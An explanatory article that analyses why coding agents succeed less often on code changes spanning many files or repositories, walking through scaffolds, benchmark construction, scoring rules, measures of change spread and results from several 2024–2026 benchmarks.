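# Why coding agents fail on changes spanning many files, and what it signals

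## What is a change spanning many files, and how is success on it scored?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools to read, edit, run and test code. A programmer gives it a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a bug or add a feature, and the agent changes the project's files by itself. Agents have become good at changes confined to one place, but they succeed much less often when a change spans many files and all the edits must be consistent with each other. There are several possible explanations. Knowing which is right matters to forecasters, who want to know how soon AI could take over AI research, and to the programmers who have to check what agents write.

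A repository is the folder that holds a software project's files and their history. A patch, or diff, is the set of lines that a change adds and removes.

### A function with twelve call sites

Take a small invented case. A shop's billing program has a function called send_invoice, which takes a customer and an amount. The shop begins to sell abroad, so its owner wants the function to take a currency as well, and wants the new argument to be mandatory: nobody should be able to send an invoice without naming a currency. The function itself sits in one file and is easy to change. The trouble is everything that uses it. Twelve places in the program call send_invoice (programmers say it has 12 call sites), and they sit in 9 other files. A configuration file lists the arguments for a job that sends invoices every night, and that list needs a currency too. So does the sample call in the documentation.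 Altogether the change covers 12 files and 15 places. (That the number 12 turns up twice is an accident.)

If an agent updates 11 of the 12 call sites, the one it missed still breaks the program. In a language such as Java or Go, a compiler checks the whole program before anyone can run it. It finds a call with two arguments to a function that takes three, and the program won't compile until someone fixes that line. Python has no such check by default. The program starts, sends invoices from eleven places and crashes when it reaches the twelfth, which may be a refund screen that staff open once a month. The compiler error is the better outcome because someone sees the mistake before the program runs.

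Giving the currency a default value, say euros, would avoid this work, because no call site would break. But every old call would then use euros, even for customers who pay in dollars, which isn't what the owner asked for.

Real changes can behave like this too. In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected changes for which developers had edited two or more repositories, then tested every combination of old and new versions. They kept a change only if the relevant tests failed in every combination except the fully updated one, which left 171 changes. In one of them, a login service and a web gateway were corrupting cookies passed between them, and fixing either program alone left logins broken. Because all other changes were filtered out, the collection shows that such changes exist but not how common they are.

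### What the agent does

An agent given the invoice request will usually search the repository for the function's name, read the files that turn up, edit them, run the project's tests, fix what broke and stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent, Codex. Software around the model sends it a text containing the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a search command. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

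In the basic loop, nothing outside the model checks whether the work is complete. If the model sends its closing message after updating eleven call sites, the job ends, even if others remain.

The software around the model is called a scaffold, or harness. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found that they give the model between 0 and 37 tools. Every one of them that lets the model act on its own gives it ways to read, search, edit and execute code. The scaffold also shortens the running text when it is about to exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. So the scaffold determines what the model can see and do, and within those limits the model decides what to search for, which results matter, what to write and when to stop.

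The scaffold seems to matter surprisingly little to success on ordinary tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models with three scaffolds each, then reran the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the scaffold flipped the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning without changes. The scaffold made a larger difference with some models. One scaffold scored 8 to 9 percentage points below the other two with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model.

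*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models through three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%, while nearly all the rest was variation from run to run. All three models were strong, so the model would surely matter more if weak ones were included. Still, success depended far more on the task than on which of these agents attempted it, which is a good reason to ask what makes a task hard.

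Scaffolds may matter more when the work is spread out. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 tasks that each need edits in several repositories. The same model, GPT-5.6-sol, solved 42.5% of them in Codex and 32.5% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. Some of that 12-task gap could be luck.

### How a benchmark task is built

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the format that most benchmarks for coding agents follow. Its 2,294 tasks come from a pool of about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 12 popular Python repositories. A pull request became a task only if it was merged, resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one of those tests go from failing to passing.

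If the billing program were a public project, the currency change could become such a task. It would have these parts:

- the repository as it stood just before the developers made the change;
- the request, in words;
- the gold patch, meaning the change that the developers themselves made;
- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in, such as a test that sends an invoice in dollars;
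- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after, such as a test that the program still adds up sales tax correctly.

The developers' original change normally contains new tests along with the new code. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to SWE-bench, uses everything in the test files as the hidden tests and the rest as the gold patch. The agent gets the repository and the request, but sees neither the gold patch nor the hidden tests. When the agent finishes, the grader applies its patch and runs two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that fail-to-pass tests check that the edit solves the issue, and pass-to-pass tests check that it has not broken something unrelated.

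The agent's patch counts as a success if the tests pass, even if it changes different files from the gold patch or uses a different design.

### All or nothing

The usual rule is that a task counts as solved only if every required test passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent solves under this rule. Wang and colleagues write the rule as a product. For a task that needs changes in R repositories,

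Success = y₁ × y₂ × … × y_R,

where each y is 1 if every required test in that repository passes and 0 otherwise. A single zero makes the whole product zero. Their best agent completed 63.6% of the individual repositories and only 42.5% of the tasks, and one reason a gap like that opens is plain arithmetic: more parts mean more chances to lose everything.

Some researchers also report partial credit. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gives both the number of complete solutions and the average share of fail-to-pass tests that an agent's patches pass. An agent that missed one call site in the invoice change might score 90% on a partial measure and zero on the strict one.

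Whether the strict score is fair depends on how the agent is used. It is right for an agent working unsupervised, because nobody can ship a billing program that crashes on refunds. But if a programmer reviews the patch and fixes a missed call site in a minute, the agent has still saved them most of an afternoon, and the strict score gives it no credit for that. Agents with a low resolve rate on changes spanning many files can therefore still be useful if someone finishes their work.

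The rule also depends on the quality of the tests. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the request passes and every other solution fails, which is a demanding standard. Ordinary tests don't check whether the agent updated the documentation, and if no test opens the refund screen, the patch with eleven call sites passes. A good patch can also fail if a hidden test requires the argument to be named currency_code and the request never mentioned that name.

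Both kinds of error are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests require details the request never stated and others because incomplete fixes can pass. In one task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the tests for a new cache (a store for quick reuse of data) covered only the error cases, so code that saved nothing and found nothing would have passed. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, and the best agent resolves 99.4% of the 642 that remain. Both faults probably affect changes spanning many files more, since there are more places the tests can fail to cover and more names they can require without the request stating them.

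### Measuring spread

Spread is how widely a required change is distributed over files, directories or repositories. The obvious way to measure it is to count files and hunks (unbroken blocks of edited lines). The invoice change touches 12 files in one repository and has 15 hunks.

A patch with several hunks often changes only one file. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (Nashid, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) examines 372 Java bugs whose fixes need at least two hunks, and in 244 of them every hunk is in the same file. The paper sorts patches into five classes by distance, from hunks within one method (Java's word for a function that belongs to a class) to hunks scattered over far-apart packages, which are groups of related files. It also scores how different the hunks are from one another, by multiplying the average difference between pairs of hunks by the natural logarithm of the number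 of hunks. Five identical hunks score 0, and five hunks with nothing in common score ln 5, about 1.61. The invoice change would score low because its edits are nearly identical. A file count would not distinguish it from a change whose fifteen edits each need separate thought.

For directories, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) uses the share of the repository's directories that lie on the path to at least one edited file. If the invoice change reaches 8 of 40 directories, that share is 0.2.

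None of these measures captures how evenly the edits fall. A patch with 90 changed lines in one file and 10 in another is mostly a one-file change with a loose end, while 50 and 50 is a real two-file change. Shayanfar and colleagues separate such cases with normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log₂ n) Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here n is the number of files, pₖ is file k's share of the changed lines, and the sum runs over all the files. The idea predates coding agents. Hassan used entropy in 2009 to study whether scattered changes make files prone to bugs, according to *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019).

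With two files, log₂ n is 1, so the fraction in front equals 1. For the 90/10 split, 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 is about −0.137 and 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 is about −0.332. Their sum is about −0.469, and the minus sign in front makes H about 0.47. For the 50/50 split, each file contributes −0.5, so H is exactly 1. A patch to a single file gets 0 by convention, since the formula would divide by zero.

Dividing by log₂ n keeps H between 0 and 1 for any number of files. But ten files with equal shares give H = 1, just as two do, so H means little without the file count. For the invoice change, suppose that every edit rewrites one line, and that seven of the calling files contain one call, one contains two and one contains three. Then H is about 0.96, which means the edits are spread almost evenly across the 12 files.

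### Many files, many lines, many dependencies

People often call a change "big" without saying in what way. A dependency is a relation in which one piece of code relies on another, so that changing one may require changing the other. The invoice program can supply examples of how files, lines and dependencies vary separately (a diff counts a rewritten line twice, once as removed and once as added):

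| Change | Files edited | Lines changed | Does existing code rely on what changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the mandatory currency | 12 | 30 | Yes, and every call must follow |
| Make send_invoice faster, same arguments | 1 | 40 | Yes, but no call needs an edit |
| Put the new year in every copyright notice | 300 | 600 | No |
| Add a self-contained report page | 1 | 1,000 | No |

The copyright notices are trivial despite their enormous spread, but a mistake in the faster function, which has no spread, would reach all 12 call sites. Shayanfar and colleagues therefore measure dependencies separately from spread, counting how many modules import the edited code and how many it imports. They note that these counts do not establish whether any particular dependent module needs to change.

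Real changes can also touch many files while altering few lines in each. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of refactoring tasks, which restructure code without changing what it does. It includes a change to NASA's flight software that touches 244 files, adding 591 lines and removing 514, or fewer than five changed lines per file on average.

Gold patches average 1.7 files and 32.8 lines in the original SWE-bench, 4.1 files and 107.4 lines in SWE-Bench Pro, and 11.5 files and 261.6 lines in SWE-Bench ProMax. All three average roughly 20 to 25 lines per file, so when an agent does worse on one of these benchmarks than on another, the averages alone cannot show whether the extra files or the extra lines caused the drop.

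## How far does success fall as a change spreads?

The cleanest way to measure the drop is to compare one agent's results on tasks from the same benchmark, grouped by the number of files they touch, because the agent, grader and projects stay the same. More often, people compare a score on an easy benchmark with a score on a hard one. This shows a larger drop, but the tasks also differ in many ways besides the number of files they touch.

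### 71 tasks out of 500

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had programmers check by hand in 2024. Most of the tasks are small. Deng and colleagues point out that the fix changes only one or two lines in 161 of them. Ganhotra found in *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* that the developers changed a single file in 429 tasks and more than one in the other 71.

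Ganhotra then looked up how the ten leading agents of late 2024 had done on those 71 multi-file tasks. Amazon's agent, which ranked first, had solved 275 of the 500 tasks (55%), including 15 of the 71. The other 260 must have been among the 429 single-file tasks, so the agent solved about 61% of single-file tasks and 21% of multi-file tasks.

The same subtraction works for the other nine agents. Their single-file rates all fall between 55% and 60%, while their multi-file rates range from 8% to 25%. The highest multi-file rate is about three times the lowest, even though the agents performed almost equally on single-file fixes, but with only 71 tasks, a good part of that range could be luck.

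The headline scores showed none of this, because 85.8% of the benchmark's tasks were single-file. An agent could have reached that score while failing every multi-file task. Amazon's agent was about a third as successful on the 71 multi-file tasks as on the rest. If it had done as well on those 71 as on the rest, it would have solved 28 more tasks, and its score would have risen from 55% to about 61%. The increase of less than six points is roughly the gap between first and tenth place.

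Agentless came fifth of the ten agents with 50.8%, but this result may hide a weakness on multi-file changes. Agentless is a scaffold that takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps to locate and repair the fault. When Deng and colleagues tried it on SWE-Bench Pro, where most changes are larger, it had so much trouble editing several files that they switched to another scaffold.

The 71 tasks are an imperfect sample of spread-out changes, because a task counts as multi-file if the developers changed several files, whether or not they had to. At least one of the ten agents solved 29 of the 71, and in 20 of those 29, at least one agent did so by editing a single file. In one scikit-learn task, four agents passed by fixing the problem in a third file instead of the two that the developers had changed, and that may be a good solution. A Django task looks more suspicious. The developers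 edited four files, including one for MySQL databases and one for SQLite, but Amazon's agent passed after editing only the SQLite file, probably because the tests never ran on MySQL.

Without those 20 tasks, 51 remain, and the ten agents together solved nine of them. This measure is too harsh, since some of the unsolved tasks presumably had one-file solutions that no agent found. Still, it suggests that 21% overstates how well Amazon's agent made changes that had to span several files.

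OpenAI has since dropped the benchmark. According to CodingFleet's *AI Coding Progress Tracker*, OpenAI considers it contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the solutions in training. The benchmark's composition doesn't seem to have been the reason. Scores were also already close to the maximum. A table in R&D World (2026) puts Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 95.0%, or 25 failures. Even if all 25 were multi-file tasks, the model solved 46 of the 71, or 65%. Memorised solutions may have helped, but the weakness of 2024 has clearly shrunk a lot on tasks of this size.

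### SWE-Bench Pro by number of files

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes how developers moved to SWE-Bench Pro as scores on Verified approached the ceiling. Deng and colleagues designed Pro to be harder and less exposed to contamination. They left out changes of ten lines or fewer and took at most about 100 tasks from any one project. Some of the code comes from startups that sold them access to private repositories. Pro's gold patches change an average of 4.1 files, compared with a little over one in Verified.

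Deng and colleagues also broke the results down by number of files, so this comparison, too, stays within one benchmark. Resolve rates were fairly steady across models on single-file tasks and fell sharply as the number of files grew. Beyond three files, the gap between the strongest and weaker models widened. On tasks with ten or more files, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still solved more than 10%, while open-source models solved almost none. In the same runs, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of all tasks and Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. Their success rates could therefore be as much as half lower on tasks with ten or more files than on the average task, and the drop from single-file tasks would be larger.

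However, the top category contains only 20 to 30 tasks. Three successes in 25 is a rate of 12%, but a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 30% could easily produce that result.

Deng and colleagues stopped each attempt in these runs after 50 turns or $2 of spending. GPT-5 solved 25.9% under these limits and 41.8% in the main results, which list the limit on turns but no limit on spending. An agent that has to read and edit a dozen files is more likely to run out of money than one that edits a single file, so some of the decline may come from having less to spend on each file. People using an agent at work wouldn't stop it at $2 if the change were worth a day of a programmer's time.

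### Whole releases

The largest drops come from comparing different benchmarks. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) builds its tasks from entire software releases. The agent gets a project at one release, plus the notes for the next, and has to make all the changes in the notes. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects. The average gold patch edits 610 lines in 20.9 files, and the largest edits 105 files. An average of 874 tests per task determine whether the agent succeeded.

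GPT-5.2 solves 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of SWE-EVO (11 of 48 tasks). With so few tasks, its true success rate on SWE-EVO could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 37%. Even 37% is only about half of 72.8%, so the small sample doesn't explain the drop.

The fall may have little to do with the number of files. A release usually bundles many pull requests. Le and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many combinations of model and scaffold had solved them, and the tasks that nobody solved contained 14.8 linked pull requests on average, against 1.7 for the easiest group. If a model has a 72.8% chance of getting any one request right, and its successes are independent, it will get all five requests in a bundle right about 20% of the time (0.728⁵ ≈ 0.20). Having to do several jobs without a mistake could therefore produce a drop of the size Le and colleagues found, even if keeping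 edits consistent across files added no difficulty.

The limits on effort were also tight. Each attempt got at most 100 model calls in one scaffold and 100 rounds in the other, fewer than five per file for the average task. Reasoning models ran at a medium reasoning setting.

And the choice of scaffold made a surprising difference for some models. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has exactly the same score on Verified as GPT-5.2. The successes on SWE-EVO were:

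| Model | In SWE-agent | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| GLM-5 | 18 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GLM-4.7 | 19 of 48 | 2 of 48 |

Le and colleagues give GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but GLM-4.7 reached 39.6% in SWE-agent. They attribute the odd GLM results to sensitivity to the scaffold. GLM-4.7 solved 19 release-sized tasks with SWE-agent and 2 with the other scaffold, so a single benchmark score can't measure its ability to make large changes. GPT-5.2 scored about the same with both scaffolds, so its large drop from Verified appears with either one.

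### Is the gap closing?

The gap has mostly closed for changes of the size found in SWE-Bench Pro. The table compares four models on Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The GPT-5.2 scores are those OpenAI announced in December 2025, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), so its Verified score is higher here than in SWE-EVO's comparison. The other scores are from R&D World's table.

| Model | Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Gap in points | Failure rate on Pro ÷ failure rate on Verified |
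|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 24.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 | 4.0 |

The gap between SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro scores is shrinking in percentage points, but the ratio of their failure rates is growing. GPT-5.2 failed about twice as often on Pro as on Verified, and Fable 5 failed four times as often. Someone could use the ratio (last column) to argue that multi-file work is falling further behind, or the point gap (the column before it) to argue the reverse.

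The argument probably no longer matters, because many of the remaining failures are caused by flaws in the benchmark. On the version that Dan and colleagues repaired, the best agent fails only about four tasks. Unless the repair removed most of the tasks with ten or more files, the best agent now solves most of those too. In 2025, the leading models solved more than a tenth of them.

Developers have responded by writing larger tasks. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects in five languages. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the tasks are written from scratch rather than taken from old pull requests, so there is no published solution for a model to memorise. A hand-written program grades each solution by what the code does. Datacurve reports that the reference solutions average 668 lines, about six times as many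 as in SWE-Bench Pro.

Datacurve contrasts this with the "single-file changes" in SWE-Bench Pro, but that description is wrong according to Deng and colleagues' own figures. DeepSWE is better evidence about long changes than about changes spread across many files, because 668 lines could be in one file or in twenty.

At first, DeepSWE reopened the gap. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, but 12% on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE score comes from a copy of the June 2026 leaderboard, posted as *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, which also lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 37%.

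The gap soon closed. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which tracks later scores, lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% in September and Gemini 4 Argon at 77.9% in October. Google's models thus went from solving about one task in eight to more than three in four. Datacurve revised its grading in June, which might explain some of the increase, but surely not most of it.

The other leading models have reached similar scores. Meta's Muse Wonder Full is at 79.0%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 Astra, at 74.1%. These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because the labs don't all use the same scaffold, and even on the public leaderboard the leaders' margins of error overlap, as Vellum noted in September.

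Other hard benchmarks follow the same pattern. In June, Fable 5 solved 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro but only 29.3% of FrontierCode, which Cognition designed to test whether code meets production standards, according to The Decoder. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 64.5% on an extended version of FrontierCode, according to Vellum, though the change in version makes this only a rough sign of progress. The tasks are also growing. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that gives agents up to 20 hours per task.

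So the gap has been moving to larger tasks and then closing there too. It is hard to tell how far this has gone for widely spread changes. Of the 48 tasks in SWE-EVO, GPT-4o solved 3, GPT-5 solved 10, GPT-5.2 solved 11 and GPT-5.4 solved 12, all in the SWE-agent scaffold. Gains appear to slow after GPT-5, although there are too few tasks to distinguish the last three models. GPT-5.4 is also several versions behind the models that score above 70% on DeepSWE. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol still failed more than half the time on the WideSWE tasks that span several repositories.

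### Private company code

The lowest scores for recent models come from companies' private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark from September that uses production code licensed from businesses. One task resembles the invoice example but is much harder. A billing service is sending out every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate looked up for the buyer's address through an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt however the business handles tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report it and still issue the invoice. Once a customer has paid, the program must file the sale with the tax service under the right invoice number.

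The instructions describe the result, and the agent has to find where in the code to make the changes. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Most of the other models had done far better on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE scores below are from LLM Reference, except Muse Spark's, which Meta reported and Vellum quotes.

| Model | DeepSWE | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
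| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 18.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.9% | 23.8% |

Every model in the table does less than half as well on Real-SWE as on DeepSWE, and a model's DeepSWE score is a poor guide to its Real-SWE score. The first four models are within three points of each other on DeepSWE, yet GPT-6 Astra succeeds twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on Real-SWE.

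Spread is only one possible explanation. Specific Labs says that brief instructions can require changes across many files, but its tasks also involve unfamiliar company rules, outside services and requests that it calls slightly underspecified. Missing detail alone can lower scores sharply. GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% when Deng and colleagues removed the lists of requirements and expected function names from SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They think this was largely because the tests rejected valid but unexpected solutions. Private code also seems harder in general. The best model in 2025 scored only 17.8% on the 276 SWE-Bench Pro tasks from startups.

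Real-SWE also has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each agent eight times on every task, for 80 attempts per agent. Repeating the runs evens out luck, but it doesn't make the ten tasks representative of the work companies need done. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13, a gap of 14. Two tasks that one model always solves and the other never does would be enough to produce a gap of 16.

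## Where do attempts at spread-out changes go wrong?

Suppose one agent updates eleven of the twelve calls to send_invoice but misses the one in the refund screen, while another updates all twelve but passes the customer's country where the currency belongs. Both score zero. A more thorough search would have prevented the first failure but not the second, so anyone who wants to improve agents needs to know which kind is common.

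Two 2026 benchmarks include analyses of what agents changed, and their conclusions differ. On SWE-Bench ProMax, agents seemed to fail mostly by leaving work out. In more than half of the best agent's failures on WideSWE, it had edited every repository that needed editing but still got something wrong.

### Refactorings left half done

Shi and colleagues built SWE-Bench ProMax, published in August 2026, from 170 real refactorings in 70 projects and seven programming languages. They excluded tasks confined to one file and rewrote every request from scratch to specify which components should change, how, and what must keep working as before. They also removed tests that checked for details the requests didn't mention. The average gold patch changes 11.5 files, or 15.9 counting test files. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested, resolved 41.2% of the tasks.

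The 244-file change to NASA's flight software, F'Prime, is an example of such a task. In C++, a header is a file of shared definitions that other files include by name. F'Prime's main header had accumulated everything from basic number types to project settings, so changing one setting forced nearly the whole framework to recompile. The task is to separate these definitions and switch the code to a new header, which NASA JPL's *FPrimeBasicTypes.hpp* (2025) describes as a single place to get the framework's types.

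A programmer could probably explain the typical edit in a minute, but finding every place that needs it is harder. The 244 files include hardware drivers, the operating system interface, build settings and the templates F'Prime uses to generate more C++ code. An agent that searched only files ending in .cpp or .hpp would miss the templates, and F'Prime could then keep generating code that relies on the old header.

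Shi and colleagues compared the number of files changed in patches from two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, with the number changed in the gold patches. The distributions are nearly the same up to about five files, then diverge. About 90% of the gold patches touch 20 files or fewer, whereas 90% of the agents' patches touch 10 or fewer.

Agents often find and edit the core files, then stop before making the same change in outlying call sites, configuration files, documentation and test fixtures (the prepared data that tests run on). Shi and colleagues call this incomplete refactoring. In the billing program, an agent might update send_invoice and its obvious callers but miss the list of arguments for the nightly job.

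Failed attempts took many more rounds than successful ones, so the agents weren't simply quitting early. On large changes, they could get stuck editing some files, seeing tests fail, undoing the edits and trying again, without ever reaching the files they had missed.

A weakness of this evidence is that it compares whole collections of patches and doesn't label individual failures. The agents' patches were narrower than the developers', but that doesn't prove narrowness caused the failures. An agent that doesn't update the documentation also produces a smaller patch, but that omission rarely makes tests fail.

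Developers also change more than the tests require. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examines developers' own patches for the mostly small tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and finds that 33% of the pieces of code were unneeded to pass the tests. Only 3% were unneeded under a stricter check. So an agent can skip a fair amount of what the developers did and still pass, but the part it skips is usually necessary work. This mostly supports Shi and colleagues, although some of the omissions they observed may be in tasks that the agents passed.

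The limits on steps and spending probably don't explain many of the failures. Shi and colleagues stopped each attempt after 300 steps or $10. The slowest combination of model and scaffold averaged 155 steps and the most expensive averaged $4.77, so most attempts must have ended before reaching either limit.

The scaffold made a big difference, however. GPT-5.2 resolved 21.8% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 41.2% in OpenHands, which has richer tools for editing files and running commands. It averaged 25 steps in mini-swe-agent and 115 in OpenHands. Twenty-five steps isn't many for finding, editing and testing a dozen files, even though one command can change several at once. But extra steps can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5 improved from 20.6% to 36.5% in OpenHands while taking slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, did worse in OpenHands. Still, GPT-5.2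 nearly doubled its score when only the scaffold changed, so it was capable of more than its mini-swe-agent result showed.

The number of files doesn't determine how hard a refactoring is, either. All twelve combinations of model and scaffold resolved a larger share of the C tasks than of the Python tasks, even though the C tasks average 17.9 files and the Python tasks 10.6, counting tests.

### Changes across repositories

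WideSWE, from September 2026, tests wider changes. Wang and colleagues collected 60 bug fixes and 60 new features, of which 107 need changes in two repositories and 13 in three. The agent gets the request and a workspace with all the repositories that need changing. Most workspaces also contain other repositories, as many as 20, and the agent has to work out which ones to change.

The best agent, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, solved 51 of the 120 tasks but completed at least one repository in 100 (83%). So in 49 tasks, it got at least one repository entirely right but still failed the task.

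Two of the researchers sorted the failed attempts into three types, starting with the final patches. If every repository that needed changes had received substantial ones, they classed the attempt as a wrong edit. Otherwise they read the trajectory, the record of everything the agent did, to see whether the agent had recognised the missing work. They called the work undelivered if it had and missed if it hadn't. The two agreed on 91.2% of the attempts before discussing the rest.

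| Agent | Failed tasks | Missed | Undelivered | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol in Codex | 69 | 38% | 3% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol in Claude Code | 81 | 31% | 1% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 78 | 26% | 6% | 68% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in Claude Code | 75 | 21% | 5% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 88 | 31% | 8% | 61% |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 96 | 30% | 9% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code | 107 | 37% | 52% | 10% |

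An agent can find code that needs changing and still leave it unchanged. One task from Sentry, a company that makes error-tracking software, was to apply the same rule in its Go, Python and Ruby libraries, or SDKs. The rule determined when to continue a trace, a record that follows one request through several programs. The agent declared, "The target is the Go SDK." It passed all 14 of the new tests for Go and none of the 35 for the other two languages. It had opened the Python library, but only as a reference while writing the Go code. Better search wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already found the code and decided that it was outside the task.

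The best agent had only two undelivered failures. In one, the fault involved a native library and the Godot game engine code that calls it. The agent correctly stated that the mistake was at the Godot call site, but then extended and tested the native library and finished without changing the call site. The library passed all 11 of its new tests, but the Godot code failed its only new test.

The most instructive wrong edit is in another Sentry task, about making Java error reports readable. One program has to send an exception (a description of an error) to a service called Symbolicator as a structured record with a type and, optionally, a module. The agent instead used plain text on both the sending and receiving sides. The two sides matched, and Symbolicator's 18 local tests passed, partly because the test the agent added also used plain text. The hidden tests sent a structured record,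 and Symbolicator failed five of the six. Checking that both ends of a change match is normally good practice, but it couldn't reveal this error because the agent had made the same mistake on both.

Gemini 3.8 Flash stands out in the table because it never got past investigating, planning or preparing in 46 of its 56 undelivered failures. In one task, a client program had to compress the data it sent to a server, and the server had to accept compressed data. Gemini planned both halves correctly, then made another 113 calls to read or search the code and changed nothing. The other models seldom do this, so the problem seems specific to Gemini 3.8 Flash in this scaffold rather than general to spread-out changes.

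### One repository at a time

One possible way to keep an agent from overlooking repositories is to give it one repository at a time. Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6-sol in Codex on the 89 tasks whose requests made sense without rewording. In each run, the agent received the full request but only one of the repositories. A task counted as solved only if every run succeeded.

| | Together | Separately |
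|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes solved, of 29 | 10 | 13 |
| Features solved, of 60 | 26 | 19 |
| All tasks solved, of 89 | 36 (40.45%) | 32 (35.96%) |
| Requests to the model per task | 94.7 | 296.6 |

Splitting the work tripled the number of requests and solved four fewer tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. Twenty tasks changed outcome between the two settings, with 12 solved only when the work was done together and 8 only when it was split. Among features, the division was 11 to 4, and a fair coin would give a result at least that uneven about one time in eight. It's plausible that separate runs help with bug fixes and hurt features, but 89 tasks aren't enough to establish it.

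The joint runs left 73 individual repositories failing. In 20 of them, the agent had changed nothing, and separate runs completed 12 of those (60%). In the other 53, the agent had made changes that didn't work, and separate runs completed only 5 (9%). A fresh attempt often supplied missing work but rarely corrected faulty work. Some of this difference comes from the experiment's design, since giving an agent a single repository strongly hints that something in it needs to change. The untouched repositories may also have been easier. Still, the gap is large. In the Sentry task, the agent had earlier taken the request to be about Go, but separate runs given the same request completed the Go, Python and Ruby libraries.

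However, the separate runs failed on 19 repositories that the joint runs had completed. In a task from Ansible, which makes software for managing computers, one program had to read records that another program stores. When the agent had both repositories, it looked up how the records were stored and queried the right table and the right field, started_at. With only one repository, it queried a different table and a field called started. In a task from the web framework Symfony, two repositories had to behave identically. In the joint run, the agent compared them and fixed a difference, while in the separate runs it left errors in both.

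These results suggest attempting the whole change in one run, then starting a new run for each repository that the agent left unchanged. Wang and colleagues didn't test that combination. It would need a way to tell repositories the agent forgot from those that didn't need to change, or the extra runs might make unwanted changes.

### Left out, or done wrong?

Shi and colleagues mostly found omissions, while Wang and colleagues mostly found wrong edits. Some of this disagreement comes from how failures are labeled. WideSWE classifies failures by repository, so if an agent edits a repository but misses a file in it, the failure counts as a wrong edit.

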